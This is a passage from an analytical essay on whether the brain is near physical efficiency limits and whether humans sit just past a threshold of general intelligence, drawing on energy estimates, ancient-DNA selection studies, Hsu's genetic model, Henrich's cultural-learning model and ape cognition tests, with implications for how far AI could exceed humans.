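He seems right on both counts. Without the tile model, Cannell's best evidence is the comparison with GPUs, which suggests that the brain is very efficient by the standards of existing chips. That comparison depends on how many operations the brain performs per second, and estimates of this differ by orders of magnitude. It also can't establish a physical limit, which has to be derived from physics rather than from the performance of other machines.

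### The claim of 79% efficiency

Ma and Guo (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, published in *National Science Review* in June. They simulated groups of neurons arranged in spheres, the shape that needed the least energy in their model. Most of these groups settled into long repeating patterns of pulses. Ma and Guo treat each pattern as a piece of stored information, and count an erasure whenever new input replaces one pattern with another. They conclude that the human brain can perform up to 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second (FLOPS, a standard measure of a computer's speed at arithmetic), for which the Landauer limit is 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they put its efficiency at 79%. Wang's (2026) commentary in the same journal, *How does the brain do more with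 less energy?*, repeats the figure and suggests that the brain may have almost reached its limit.

Dividing the 2.37 watts by the energy per bit shows how many erasures this assumes:

$$\frac{2.37}{2.97\times10^{-21}} \approx 8\times10^{20}\ \text{per second}$$

That comes to about 9 billion bits per second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated a little over 7 bits per neuron per second, about a billion times fewer.

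A neuron's pulses could not carry so much information under any assumptions. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second. Suppose that the exact moment of each pulse mattered, down to the Planck time of 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds, a resolution that Ma and Guo themselves consider as the physical limit. Stating when a pulse occurred within a given second would then take

$$\log_2\frac{1}{5.39\times10^{-44}} \approx 144\ \text{bits}$$

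A neuron firing as fast as it can would convey at most 144,000 bits a second, which is still about 65,000 times too few.

The number probably comes from how Ma and Guo convert brain activity into computer arithmetic. Eight hundred billion billion erasures is 128 times 6.24 × 10^18, as if every floating-point operation erased two 64-bit numbers. Nobody has found neurons doing arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, as computers do, and Ma and Guo concede that their spheres are not well suited to it. Their second method of estimating the brain's computing power gave 1.72 × 10^18 FLOPS, which would put the efficiency at about 22% in the same calculation.

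Counting every movement of every ion channel as an operation could justify a number of this size. But a single pulse involves a great many channels, and most of their movements serve only to produce that pulse. The 79% would then describe how the brain runs its machinery, and would not show that the brain processes information using close to the least possible energy. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference, and it is too rough to support a claim that evolution has left no room for improvement.

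### Thinking and sending messages

A different kind of estimate starts from the energy that brain cells use. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used to combine incoming signals, which they counted as computation, from the energy used to send pulses to other neurons. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that of the brain's 20 watts, computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

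Even the 0.1 watts is well above the physical minimum. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy as the ideal. Their earlier estimate of 7 bits a second per neuron gives a similar result. At that rate, the total for the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons is 1.1 × 10^11 bits a second, so 0.1 watts is about 9 × 10^-13 joules per bit, or 300 million times the Landauer limit.

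The result depends on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation comes close to the physical limit. Since so little energy is classed as computation, it is not surprising that part of it appears almost as efficient as physics allows.

Levy and Calvert also found signs of good design. They calculated how many incoming signals a neuron should combine before it fires to get the most bits for its energy, including the energy used for communication. They got about 2,000, close to the 2,500 that they derived from data. A neuron may therefore be near the best design possible with its materials and still use a hundred million times the minimum energy that physics allows.

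Communication also dominates energy use in computers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip can take about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory about 64,000 times as much. A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses, in the same place it uses it. A GPU keeps the equivalent numbers in separate memory and has to move them to the processor repeatedly. Cannell calculated that a GPU would need about 300 kilowatts to read a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second. The brain sends only neurons' outputs over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. Engineers can copy this advantage of layout, and designers of chips that combine memory and processing are trying to do so.

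### Efficiency and total ability

Even if nothing could do more than the brain on 20 watts, a machine with the same efficiency and 20 megawatts could do a million times as much. Existing computers are less efficient than the brain, but they can use far more power. Ma and Guo's estimate of the brain's computing power is higher than most others. Matching it would take almost four computers like Frontier, which performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOPS, and about 78 megawatts. The largest data centres already draw several times that much power.

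*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that energy is a decisive obstacle, because a superintelligence built from present-day semiconductors would need more than civilisation can supply. The paper does not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle. Its argument depends on an estimate of how much computation a superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. The argument also weakens as chips or programs become more efficient.

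Training also uses a lot of energy. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That much energy could run a brain for about 5,700 years. But a company needs to train a model only once to run as many copies as it has chips for, while every person has to learn to read separately.

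The brain's efficiency affects how soon far better minds might be built, but not whether they are possible. Cannell reasoned that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they matched it, or for much less time if AI sped up the work. If the brain is already close to those limits, later gains have to come from better programs or from more chips and electricity, which take time to add.

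An engineered mind can also run faster if it uses more power. Cannell thought the brain is slow because it has so little energy, and that its slowness lets it keep an enormous memory in constant use. By his estimate, an artificial brain of the same efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and 10 megawatts at a billion. Ten megawatts is half of what the Frontier supercomputer uses, but it would make something the size of a head much hotter than the surface of the sun. An engineer would have to spread the machine out, so its signals would travel farther. They could still arrive sooner than signals in the brain. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a 100-metre hall in 0.7 microseconds, while the fastest axons take about a millisecond, some 1,500 times as long, to carry a signal 10 centimetres across the brain.

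More power and speed do not automatically produce a better mind. A million brains' worth of computing could run a million ordinary thinkers, or one ordinary thinker very fast, and neither would necessarily have an idea that no human could have.

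## Whether humans are barely past a threshold of general intelligence

Physics leaves room for machines far larger and faster than brains, but that does not show where humans stand on the scale of intelligence. The threshold claim is that humans have only just enough general intelligence to start a technological civilization.

The claim is vague until someone specifies what counts as starting a civilization, since farming, writing and experimental science may each need a different minimum level of intelligence. It also matters whose ability counts. If one person in ten thousand can invent a plough and everyone else can learn to use it, a tribe can begin farming with a lower average ability than if every family had to invent its own. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly asked whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the smartest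 person ever before runaway progress begins. He added that people might not be intelligent enough to design such a machine, and their having started a civilization doesn't show whether they are.

The threshold may also involve several traits. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), anthropologists have struggled to find any one trait that explains the human capacity for technology. If that capacity required several, such as language, memory and patience, humans could be barely past the minimum in one and well past it in another.

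For the timing argument, the threshold is best understood as the lowest level of inherited ability at which a population would develop farming and eventually science, given a suitable climate and enough time.

### The timing argument

*How good are humans at mathematics?* (2023), a web essay, gives a clear version of the argument:

1. Selection raises a species' intelligence slowly.
2. A species that becomes able to start a civilization soon does so.
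3. Civilization then develops much faster than genes can change.
4. The first species to cross the threshold is therefore still close to it.

Suppose that ability rises by *r* per generation, that a species waits *D* generations between crossing the threshold and starting to farm, and that *C* generations have passed since then. Its distance past the threshold is

$$r\,(D + C)$$

The main dates, at 25 years to a generation, are roughly these:

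| Event | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee ancestors separate | 7 million | 280,000 |
| Ancestral brains are a third of their present size | 3 million | 120,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* appears, with a brain of modern size | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| Signs of symbolic thought | 77,000 | 3,100 |
| Farming | 10,000 | 400 |
| The first large cities | 5,000 | 200 |
| Modern experimental science | 400 | 16 |

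*C* is therefore about 400. The brain grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 by the time of the first *Homo sapiens*, so *r* is roughly 0.008 cubic centimetres per generation. At that pace, 400 generations would add about 3 cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoonful. Even if the first *Homo sapiens* had already crossed the threshold, 12,000 generations would add only about 100 cubic centimetres, and the brains of two healthy adults often differ by more than that.

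However, brain volume is a poor guide to ability. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the human brain kept changing shape long after it had reached its present size, and took its modern form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the new shape made people more intelligent.

### The long wait for farming

*Homo sapiens* lived without farming for about 290,000 of its 300,000 years, which makes step 2 look doubtful. *How good are humans at mathematics?* treats this delay as further evidence for the threshold claim, since a species far above the threshold would not have needed so long. The paper suggests that a group of five-year-olds on a terraformed Mars might take another couple of hundred thousand years to build a technological civilization.

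The argument then works whether the wait before farming was short or long, because a short wait gives selection no time to raise ability much further, and a long one suggests that people were only just capable of farming. But the second inference holds only if ability determined when farming began.

*How minimal is our intelligence?* argues that climate and food determined when cities arose. A city needs a food supply that lasts through bad years, and grain, unlike bananas, keeps for several years. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had an unusual variety of wild grains, and its climate stabilised when the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger had similarly argued in 2001 that farming was close to impossible in the glacial period, because the climate was dry and changed abruptly, and the air held too little carbon dioxide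 for crops to grow well.

People in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea all took up farming independently within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of New Guinea's farmers had by then lived apart from those of the Middle East for some 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations. Their common ancestors probably already had the ability to farm, since it would be a strange coincidence if every group had evolved it separately at nearly the same time.

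The climate explanation has difficulty accounting for the previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* lived through all of it and, as far as anyone can tell, never farmed, whereas in the present warm period farming began within about 2,000 years. *How minimal is our intelligence?* argues that people were then still tied to the lakes and rivers of Africa, because they needed fish for a fatty acid that the growing brain requires, until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make it from other foods. That can't be the whole explanation, because some people had left Africa before that change. *Homo sapiens* skeletons from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in Israel, are roughly 90,000 to 120,000 years old. A better explanation may be that people were few and scattered, so they had less need to farm and lost inventions more easily.

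If slightly lower ability was the reason, humans crossed the threshold between about 110,000 and 50,000 years ago and could have improved over the 2,000 to 4,400 generations since. If a small population was the reason, humans could have crossed it much earlier.

### Recent selection in ancient DNA

How far a species could climb in that time depends on *r*, which can be much larger than the growth of skulls suggests. A single new mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, but a trait that depends on thousands of existing variants can shift without any of them spreading to everyone. Imagine 10,000 places in the genome where half of all copies are a version that slightly raises ability. If each person had one copy at each place, the average person would carry 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of

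$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 50$$

Selection could therefore raise the average by a full standard deviation just by making each helpful version slightly commoner, from 50% to 50.5%.

Natural selection may have changed human cognition recently. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was among them, after accounting for how the people were related. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. They also found shifts of about one standard deviation, within 10,000 years, in combinations of variants that predict complex traits today, including a rise in those that predict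 better cognitive performance.

A rise of one standard deviation in such a score predicts a much smaller rise in ability. If the score accounts for a tenth of the differences between people's test results, the predicted rise is about 0.3 standard deviations (√0.1), or about 5 IQ points. Akbari and colleagues also warn that researchers measured the effects in industrialised societies, so it is unclear what the same variants did for a Bronze Age farmer. Their most strongly selected variants affect blood, immunity and inflammation several times more often than expected by chance, but mental traits no more often than expected.

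Other studies agree only in part. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, published in the same month, examined 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. Their scores for general cognition rose over time, but their scores based on fast-evolving stretches of DNA, which the researchers connect with language, stayed flat for nearly 20,000 years. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* found that scores for cognition were level or fell slightly between the early Upper Palaeolithic and the arrival of farming. A 2023 review, *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, calls the data on selection for education and income conflicting. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants associated with more schooling had become rarer in Iceland over the twentieth century.

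Geneticists have good reason to be wary of such scores. Groups of people differ in both their genes and their circumstances, so a variant that is common in a well-fed or well-schooled group can seem to cause the group's advantage. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how researchers reported selection on height for years before learning in 2019 that this error explained all or nearly all of the signal. Schooling varies with family and class even more than height does, which makes the error harder to remove.

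Even a sound result about the last 10,000 years in one region would not cover the period that matters most. Whalen's *10,000 Years of Human Evolution Reveals Natural Selection Is Accelerating* reports that David Reich, one of the researchers behind the large 2026 study, places that period between one and two million years ago, which is too far back for ancient DNA to reach. The recent evidence does weaken step 1, because it suggests that selection can noticeably change a trait of this kind in 400 generations, but it does not suggest that selection kept changing the trait in one direction for thousands of generations.

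### The costs of intelligence

Selection may seldom favour more intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, August 2026) collects the evidence. Large brains use a lot of energy, lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and reduce litter size. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reported in 2016 that, for these reasons, larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat almost anything, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists do not list brain size among the traits that helped. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years with very little brain, whereas humans took only 300,000 years to invent weapons that could cause their own extinction. Klotz concludes that general intelligence has not been shown to help species survive in the long term and may make their survival less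 likely.

That conclusion has little bearing on the threshold claim, because a trait spreads if it helps individuals leave more descendants, even if it also makes the species more likely to go extinct. Klotz draws this distinction too, and cites a study in which birds with larger brains for their size died less often. The burden on individual parents matters more here. A mother who has to nurse each child for an extra year bears fewer children, so a larger brain spreads only if it saves more children than the delay prevents. The benefits may also have been small for long stretches. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) that early humans kept making the same tools for a million years at a time.

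Human brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, which suggests that further growth no longer brought a net advantage. If ability levelled off too, it did so because extra intelligence brought no net advantage, rather than because selection ran out of time. That would make the timing argument much weaker. A species whose ability has stayed level for 12,000 generations could be slightly or far above the threshold, and the only evidence that humans were slightly above it is their failure to farm in the previous warm period.

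### The floor and the ceiling

Even if humans are barely past a threshold of general intelligence, we cannot infer from this how much more intelligent a mind could be, just as we cannot work out how tall people can grow from the minimum height for a fairground ride.

Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that language-based intelligence reaches a ceiling because natural selection cannot act on any further improvement. Even if that is true, the ceiling would limit only what selection produces, not what engineers could build. Similarly, people can be trained to sing opera well even though selection did not favor that ability.

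Some other evidence about headroom comes from comparing brains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving a brain into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. They found that among primates, a brain's weight rises almost in proportion to its number of neurons. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, is close to what this rule predicts. A chimpanzee brain has an estimated 28 billion, so by this measure the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

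If tripling the amount of ordinary primate brain tissue helped take our ancestors from simple tools to calculus, there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at 86 billion neurons. Humans probably have that number because of limits on food and the size of the birth canal, which are unrelated to thinking.

This is only modest support, because intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as a human's. The long-finned pilot whale is a stronger counterexample, because its cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as a human's. Much of the human advantage may also come from learning from other people, which a neuron count doesn't measure.

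### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Differences between people also provide evidence. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), by the physicist Stephen Hsu, describes a study that followed mathematically talented children from age 13. All scored in about the top 1%, but the highest scorers, who reached a level found in one child in 10,000, were still much more likely than the lowest scorers in the group to earn a doctorate, win tenure or register a patent. Greater ability therefore continued to make a difference even at the highest levels the study measured.

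Hsu estimated a much larger possible gain. He assumed that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that their small effects add up. In the model with 10,000 places and a standard deviation of 50, a person with every helpful version would have 5,000 more of them than average, which is 100 standard deviations. The mathematician John von Neumann, Hsu's example of extreme genius, would be about 6 standard deviations above average. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular account in Nautilus, Hsu converts the result to more than 1,000 IQ points.

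The figure depends heavily on how common the harmful versions are. If each has a frequency *p* and there are *N* places, the average person carries *Np* of them, and removing them all raises ability by

$$\frac{Np}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{Np}{1-p}}$$

standard deviations. With *p* at one half, that gives 100. But Hsu's data suggested that the harmful version is usually the rarer one, and in his own more detailed example *p* is 10%, which gives only 33. *N* is uncertain too. He estimated it from how many extra genetic differences separate people whose abilities are further apart, and found about 40 for each standard deviation, against statistical noise of 50 to 100.

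Breeders have shown that many small genetic effects can add up to change a trait greatly. After more than 100 generations of selection on maize, the gap between the strains with the most and the least oil was about 32 times the original standard deviation. Broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957, but modern broilers are prone to lameness and heart failure. Those problems matter little to a farmer who slaughters the birds at six weeks, whereas a person would have to live with any similar side effects for decades.

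The biologist PZ Myers made this objection to Hsu in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), and also complained that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. He compared Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing the fastest option for every component and ends up with seats, steering and brakes that nobody would want. Alexander replied that if higher intelligence usually meant less of other good things, clever people should be sicklier than average, but they tend to be taller, fitter and longer-lived. People with an IQ of 115 are about 20% more likely to reach the age of 76 than people with an IQ of 100. He suggested several reasons why evolution might have left such useful variants rare, including a steady supply of harmful mutations and food shortages in the ancestral environment.

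Alexander's reply works well within the ordinary range, but he conceded that it may fail outside that range. If ten genes protect the heart and each has a version that trades some protection for intelligence, a person can safely have one or two of those versions but perhaps not all ten.

The same problem affects Hsu's assumption that effects add up. In his example, nearly everyone alive carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful versions. A straight line may fit people in that range very well, but his ideal person carries no harmful versions, and no data exist near that point. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* also points out that the scores researchers use to predict IQ include variants that accompany high ability without causing it. Collecting those variants in one person would not raise that person's ability.

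Hsu himself wrote in Nautilus that IQ scores may have no meaning at such levels. His argument makes it plausible that a human brain could be better than any that has existed, since nobody has had more than a small part of the possible advantage. It does not support a figure of 100 standard deviations, or even 33.

### Broken rocket cars

Some people argue that because the brains of the slowest and the cleverest people are almost identical in design, the distance between them must be tiny on the full scale of intelligence, and AI will cross it very quickly. Katja Grace (2015) replied in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post for AI Impacts, that the cleverest people may have better-made copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

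Grace imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may take only an afternoon to repair, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. Designing a rocket car from scratch could take two centuries. So an inventor whose own car can't yet match the slowest can't infer from the similarity of the cars in the yard that it will match the fastest soon after. Grace added that a dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living one, and that AI's passing the level of the dead did not mean it was about to pass the living.

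Genetics offers a simple reason to expect many slightly broken copies. Suppose that mutation turns a working letter of DNA into a harmful one at a rate *u*, and that each harmful copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a share *s*. The harmful version becomes commoner until selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them, at a frequency of about

$$q = \frac{u}{s}$$

If one DNA letter in a hundred million is miscopied and each error reduces fitness by 0.1%, the frequency of the faulty version at each letter, *q*, is 1 in 100,000. If ten million letters can go wrong in this way, and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries about 200 faults, with a standard deviation of about 14. Some people will therefore carry fewer faults than others, regardless of how hard it is to design a better brain.

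Hsu's data fit this picture in one respect. Pairs of people who were both below average in ability had more genetic differences between them than pairs who were both above average, as expected if there are many ways for a brain to be slightly broken and few for it to work perfectly. But the variants in his calculation are too common to be explained by a balance between mutation and selection. For that balance to hold a harmful variant at 10%, the variant would have to reduce reproductive success by about one part in ten million, which is hundreds of times too small for selection to overcome chance in a population the size of our ancestors'. Such variants probably became common by chance, or because they had benefits elsewhere in the body.

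If Grace is right about most of the variation, repairing every fault would produce the best possible version of the present human design. That person might be far cleverer than von Neumann, but would not be evidence of what a different design could do. A reader suggested to Grace that computers might also improve quickly by becoming better-made copies of one design. She answered that engineers working hard on AI would be unlikely to have a good design but only broken copies of it, because they would already have made the easy repairs. She still thought that AI far beyond human ability was likely, but she did not base this on the similarity between a genius's brain and anyone else's.

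## Culture, universality and specialization as explanations of the human lead

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but only humans have built telescopes and sewers. If the extra neurons explain most of that lead, a machine with far more computing power might open up a similar lead over people. Other explanations give less reason to expect this. People may owe their lead mainly to knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. Humans may already be able to understand anything that any mind could, in which case no mind could be of a higher kind. Or humans may not be generally intelligent, only very good at what they need to do.

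### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture explains the human lead. People copy one another so well that discoveries survive the people who made them, and each generation can add to what it inherits. The result is *cumulative culture*, a stock of skills that no single person could have invented. Henrich's examples include Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships got stuck in the ice of the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families lived well. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice.

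Henrich had published a model of the process in 2004. Suppose that everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilful member. The typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary by an amount β, and now and then one turns out better than the original. The group's average skill then changes each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

In Joseph Henrich's model of cultural learning, α measures how much skill is typically lost in copying, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is seven times β, skill grows in groups of more than about 600 people and declines in smaller ones, because a large group is more likely to contain a lucky improvement. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that the evidence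 does not support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools.

*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes much further than he does. It calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none" and attributes the human lead to an inborn urge to imitate. It also suggests that a cat's brain could probably match GPT-4 as a language model if someone could set its synapse strengths directly.

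Chimpanzees raised in human homes are evidence against the claim that culture alone explains the human lead. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son. After nine months she responded to dozens of spoken phrases but had not said a word. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, but those that later learned signs also rarely got beyond short strings of them. They absorbed little of the human culture around them. The human brain must therefore differ in some important way, even if only in how well it learns from others.

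### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared apes with humans too young to have gone to school. They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. All of them did the same 16 tasks, which took each one three to five hours altogether. In one physical task, an experimenter hid a reward under a cup and then moved the cups around. In one social task, she showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem and then let the child or ape try.

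If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones. These are the average shares of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
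| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' attention and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills.

Two of the 16 tasks account for much of the pattern. In one, which had a single trial, 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to retrieve a reward that was out of reach, compared with 23% of the children. Without that task, the children lead on physical tasks by 73% to 67%. Without the test of learning by watching, which had only three trials, their lead on social tasks shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Their lead is still clearly larger on social tasks than on physical ones, but the contrast is smaller than in the overall averages.

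The children were also better at inferring hidden causes, such as working out which cup held a reward when one rattled (85% against 61% for chimpanzees). Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the distinctively human skill may be understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts.

A later experiment raises doubts about how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons, which scored much like the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than five times as heavy. If the tests barely separate macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence of equal ability. Schmitt and colleagues also warn that the original tests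 were built around human skills and may underestimate both what other primates can do and how much species differ. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that even birds do well on tests of this kind.

The chimpanzees were also much older, ten years on average, while the children were two and a half and their brains still had years of growth ahead. By the age of ten, the children would have done far better on the physical tasks, partly through learning and partly because their brains had matured. A comparison at two and a half cannot separate these causes.

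### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Another experiment seemed to show a chimpanzee outperforming human adults. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) described a task in which five numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touch screen before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries.

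When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, nine university students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu all got about 80% right, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his ability to the near-photographic memory of some children.

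But Ayumu had practised the task, unlike the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave practice to two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, recounts how the original claim spread widely anyway, and reports that two students in a further experiment learned to beat Ayumu. Comparing an expert of one species with beginners of another can reverse a result, so the task does not show that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

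Other evidence suggests that humans have more working memory than chimpanzees. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind at once, give or take one, like a child of four or five. They compared this with the traditional estimate of seven for human adults, and argued that the difference helps explain why only humans can handle ideas nested inside other ideas. If they are right, culture cannot explain all of the human lead.

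The memory gap between chimpanzees and humans may be smaller than two items against seven. In an experiment described in The Conversation, chimpanzees searching boxes for food had to remember which ones they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues quote a view that people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven by using memory strategies. People can learn such strategies from others, so part of the apparent difference in brainpower may be cultural.

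### What a machine would inherit

If culture explains most of the human lead, the long wait for farming may reflect a slow build-up of knowledge more than low ability, which weakens the timing argument. In that case, a brilliant machine without access to human knowledge might do as badly as Franklin's sailors.

Developers don't have to start a machine that way. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much. Written records leave out much practical knowledge, such as how bread dough should feel, but a machine with cameras and hands could learn some of that too.

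Machines can also pass on what they learn without the losses in Henrich's model, because an owner can copy an improved program exactly. This makes α zero, so average skill rises even when *N* is small.

*Limits to Learning* argues that no mind can learn much beyond what its data support. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed centuries of human play within days because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. Most real-world problems don't allow that much practice. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems such as cancer. Cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

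This is a good argument against very sudden progress in experimental science but a weaker one against machines that surpass people. Two scientists often draw very different conclusions from the same data, and a better mind could also choose more informative experiments. If machines, however large, level off near the best human experts wherever new data are scarce, that would favor the cultural account. If a large system kept finding things in old data that every expert had missed, that would suggest that individual brainpower matters more.

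### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's objection to AI optimism is that people do not yet understand how minds work. He also holds that no mind could be of a higher kind than the human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, so these computers differ only in speed and storage. Deutsch thinks that minds able to create explanations have reached a similar limit. He argues that believing in something explicable but permanently beyond human understanding would be no better than believing in the supernatural.

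The analogy with computers does not prove this, because being able to carry out any computation does not guarantee being able to understand everything. A patient clerk with enough paper could work through any program by hand without knowing what it was for, just as a person can check each line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

The comparison with the supernatural doesn't prove it either. An explanation that involves nothing supernatural might still have so many interdependent parts that no human could keep enough of them in mind to see how they fit together. Deutsch can reply that people extend their memories with notes and computers, and may one day extend their brains. But a person with a sufficiently extended brain would have the kind of better mind whose possibility is in question.

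Even if Deutsch is right, minds of the same kind can differ enormously in practice. A clerk who performed one arithmetic step a second without resting would need 53 billion years, nearly four times the age of the universe, to repeat one second of the Frontier supercomputer's work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between minds that are faster than ours, minds that consist of many minds working together, and minds that are better in quality. Deutsch's argument excludes only minds that are better in quality.

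Speed and numbers do not help in the same way. A scientist who could think a thousand times as fast would get through forty years' worth of thinking in about two weeks. A thousand copies of her at normal speed would be less useful, because some steps depend on earlier ones. If a share *q* of a project has to happen in sequence and *n* copies split the rest, they finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

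$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/n}$$

When *q* is 10%, ten copies are about five times as fast as one, but even a million copies are not quite ten times as fast.

People's ability to learn from superhuman machines is some evidence for Deutsch's view. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then got better at finding the program's moves in positions that used the same ideas, although there was no comparison group. If a machine produced a theory that kept making correct predictions, but the best scientists could not follow it after decades of teaching, that would be evidence against Deutsch. It would not strictly refute him, since he sets no deadline for understanding.

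### The dispute over the word "general"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to humans, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

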